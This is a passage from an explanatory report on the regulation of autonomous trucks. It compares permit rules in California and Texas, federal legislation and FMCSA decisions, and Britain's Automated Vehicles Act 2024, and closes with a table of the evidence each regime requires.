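The DMV still issued the first heavy-truck permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, a few days after the lawsuit. These permits cover only the first stage, which requires a safety driver behind the wheel. The companies may not test on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less unless the trucks are on a direct route between destinations. By 17 August, Kodiak was running a handful of trucks, mostly near its office in Mountain View. Neither company may yet run trucks without a driver in California, including for commercial service.

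*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes similar wariness and litigation as trucks move from tests into regular service. In California, the opposition has so far led to a court case and some delay, but no requirement for a permanent driver.

### Texas

Texas let companies start before it introduced permits. A 2017 law, Senate Bill 2205, allowed self-driving vehicles to operate with no one on board if they could obey traffic law and were registered and insured. It also barred cities from making their own rules. Companies did not need a state permit, which helps explain why Aurora began its service there and not in California, where it could not even test.

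Senate Bill 2807, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires a company to get authorisation from the Texas DMV before it operates driverless vehicles commercially. The requirement applies from 28 May 2026. The company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public.

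The biggest difference from California is that Texas does not require a set number of test miles or separate stages. It relies mainly on what a company declares beforehand and on the state's power to intervene afterwards. This lets a well-prepared company start much sooner, but the state may not discover a poor safety argument until after a crash or near miss.

Aurora's trucks were already carrying freight between Dallas and Houston when Abbott signed the law, so Texas was adding controls to an existing service rather than deciding whether to allow it. No documented evidence links the law to a particular demonstration or crash.

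### The beer run reaches Congress

The best-documented use of the beer run in a legislative debate was in Washington. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have given the federal government the main role in regulating the safety of self-driving cars but did not cover heavy trucks. Graham (2017) reported in *Trucks Could Join Autonomous Vehicles Bill in Senate* that senators then had to decide whether to include heavy trucks in their own bill.

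The Senate commerce committee held a hearing on this question on 13 September. Hernandez described the beer run and said Colorado's experience showed it was time to plan for automated trucks. He called the run a "proof of concept" that self-driving vehicles would play a "critical role" in improving traffic safety, but one escorted trip was weak evidence for that. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance repeated the claim in its summary for the police and inspectors it represents, *Col. Scott G. Hernandez Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee* (2017).

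Hernandez's practical questions were more useful. He asked whether a person resting in a moving automated truck would be on duty, and how an inspector could stop a truck with nobody inside. He also asked who would help with the inspection, because drivers normally operate the lights and brakes while the inspector checks them. Colorado's officials had thought about such details partly because they had worked with Otto.

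The other witnesses included the heads of the truck maker Navistar, the American Trucking Associations and the National Safety Council. Ken Hall, the Teamsters' second most senior officer, called the subject "of vital importance to American workers" (Hall, 2017, *Testimony of Ken Hall*).

The Senate committee left heavy trucks out of the AV START Act, which it approved that October, as the Teamsters wanted. Hernandez's testimony had not persuaded the senators to include them, making this a rare case of a union's campaign prevailing over the demonstration. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it expired at the end of 2018.

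Lawmakers later returned to trucks. In July 2025 Representative Vince Fong introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would allow driverless trucks to operate between states under a national framework. The BUILD America 250 Act, a federal transport bill, followed in May 2026. When the Department of Transportation published its national strategy that September, it was still relying on its existing powers.

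### Federal rules for a truck without a driver

Federal rules require someone in the truck to do many small tasks. For example, the driver must place warning triangles or flares on the road within ten minutes of a breakdown, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do.

In 2023 Waymo and Aurora asked the federal trucking agency, FMCSA, to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024 because the companies had not shown that the beacons would be at least as safe. Aurora sued in January 2025, and that October FMCSA gave it a temporary waiver for its beacons. Industry pressure may have helped, but a new administration that favoured automated driving had taken office since the refusal, so the lawsuit may not have been the deciding factor.

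The type of warning matters because a loaded truck takes a long distance to stop. A triangle placed well behind a broken-down vehicle may warn other drivers earlier than a light on the cab, particularly beyond a hill or bend. A company could compare the two by testing on a track how soon drivers notice each one, but miles driven without a breakdown would not show which works better.

FMCSA is also working on a broader rule that could change the requirements for commercial licences, drug testing, driving, vehicle parts and inspections. The agency first asked for public comments in 2018, a year after Hernandez raised some of the same issues, and issued its latest preliminary notice in 2023. The formal proposal is now overdue, and Lockridge reports that the strategy did not give a new date. After publishing the proposal, FMCSA must still take comments before it can adopt a final rule.

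The strategy, released on 3 September, sets priorities through 2030 but does not change any regulation. It promises an emergency-response framework so that police and firefighters can tell whether a truck is switched on, contact a remote operator and move the vehicle safely. Besides its early work on a performance standard, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance from 2017 and 2018.

The department also decided that automated vehicles must work on existing roads, and it does not expect states to build special infrastructure first. Companies therefore cannot rely on a future smart highway to solve their problems with roadworks. This policy differs sharply from the approach in the 1997 demonstration near San Diego, where the organisers put magnets in the road.

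Rules for trucks that cross state lines still differ from state to state. In August 2026 Aurora could run trucks without a driver in Texas if it had the state's authorisation, but needed a safety driver in California. The department hopes to make state rules more consistent but does not intend to override the states' traditional authority over traffic.

### Britain's different route

The United Kingdom allowed testing first and then spent years working out how to authorise self-driving vehicles for regular use. In 2015, the Department for Transport published a code of practice explaining that companies could test on public roads under existing law if the vehicle was roadworthy and insured and a test driver or operator was ready to take control. Police and courts could consider whether a company had followed the code, although it was not law.

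From 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reviewed the law on self-driving vehicles and held three rounds of public consultation. Their recommendations led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act's origins are much better documented than those of the American state laws, and it did not result from a single crash or a demonstration.

The Act sets up a national system for authorising vehicles. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because average crash figures include drunk or distracted drivers. It is also harder to measure, because no official count separates the miles driven by careful people from the rest.

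Each authorised vehicle will have a company responsible for how it drives. When the system is in control, the person in the driver's seat will generally not be liable for driving offences. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. This is close to Stilgoe's argument that companies should share what they learn from failures.

Two other provisions would have been relevant to events in the United States. One will make it a crime for a company to give false or incomplete safety information in certain circumstances, which Cruise later admitted doing in its report on the San Francisco crash. The other will forbid companies to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself. The caption on Tesla's 2016 video would be an obvious candidate for a case under this rule. Otto's film is less clear,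 because the company was promoting a prototype, not selling viewers a finished truck.

The full system is not yet in force. The government has aimed to introduce it in the second half of 2027, with limited passenger pilots before then. On that schedule, Britain will have taken about 12 years to get from its testing code to general authorisation. Texas took no comparable intermediate step and had driverless trucks on its highways in 2025.

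### What regulators accept as proof

In 2016, Colorado closely reviewed one truck for one trip. Most later regulatory systems cover a whole fleet or service and differ mainly in how much a regulator checks before vehicles can operate without a driver.

| Rules | Evidence before driverless use | Official checks | Required miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Otto in 2016 | certified safety assessment, vehicle, drivers and insurance; tests of failure plans | staged tests, truck inspection, safety audit, weekly briefings and over 200 miles of observed driving | no published minimum |
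| Colorado since 2017, if the system can obey every law | none submitted in advance | none in advance | none |
| Colorado since 2017, if it cannot | application with safety information and self-certification | approval by the State Patrol and transportation department | none |
| California, heavy trucks since April 2026 | test record and, for deployment, a safety case | a separate permit at each stage | 500,000 in each of two test stages |
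| Texas since May 2026 | company's statements about the vehicle and a plan for emergencies | state authorisation | none |
| Britain, under the 2024 Act | evidence that the vehicle meets national safety principles | national authorisation | none in the Act |

Colorado's officials watched Otto's truck more directly than many regulators would today. But they reduced the risk with a convoy, and they did not have to decide whether hundreds of such trucks could run every night without one. Their checks were reasonable for a single escorted trip but would not have been enough for a regular service.

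The 2017 law would probably prevent Colorado from requiring those checks for all trucks that can obey the law, because it bars agencies from holding automated systems to different standards from human drivers. Human drivers do not have to submit a safety case or pass weekly performance reviews. But a licensing test works for people partly because examiners can assume that an adult who drives well for half an hour also understands what a pedestrian is, and Uber's software in Tempe showed that they cannot assume this about a machine.

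California asks for the most evidence of the three states and is the only one to require a safety case. Texas can act faster when something goes wrong than it could before 2026, but it still asks for little independent proof at the start. Britain has the clearest safety target, but officials have not yet shown how they will decide whether a vehicle meets it.
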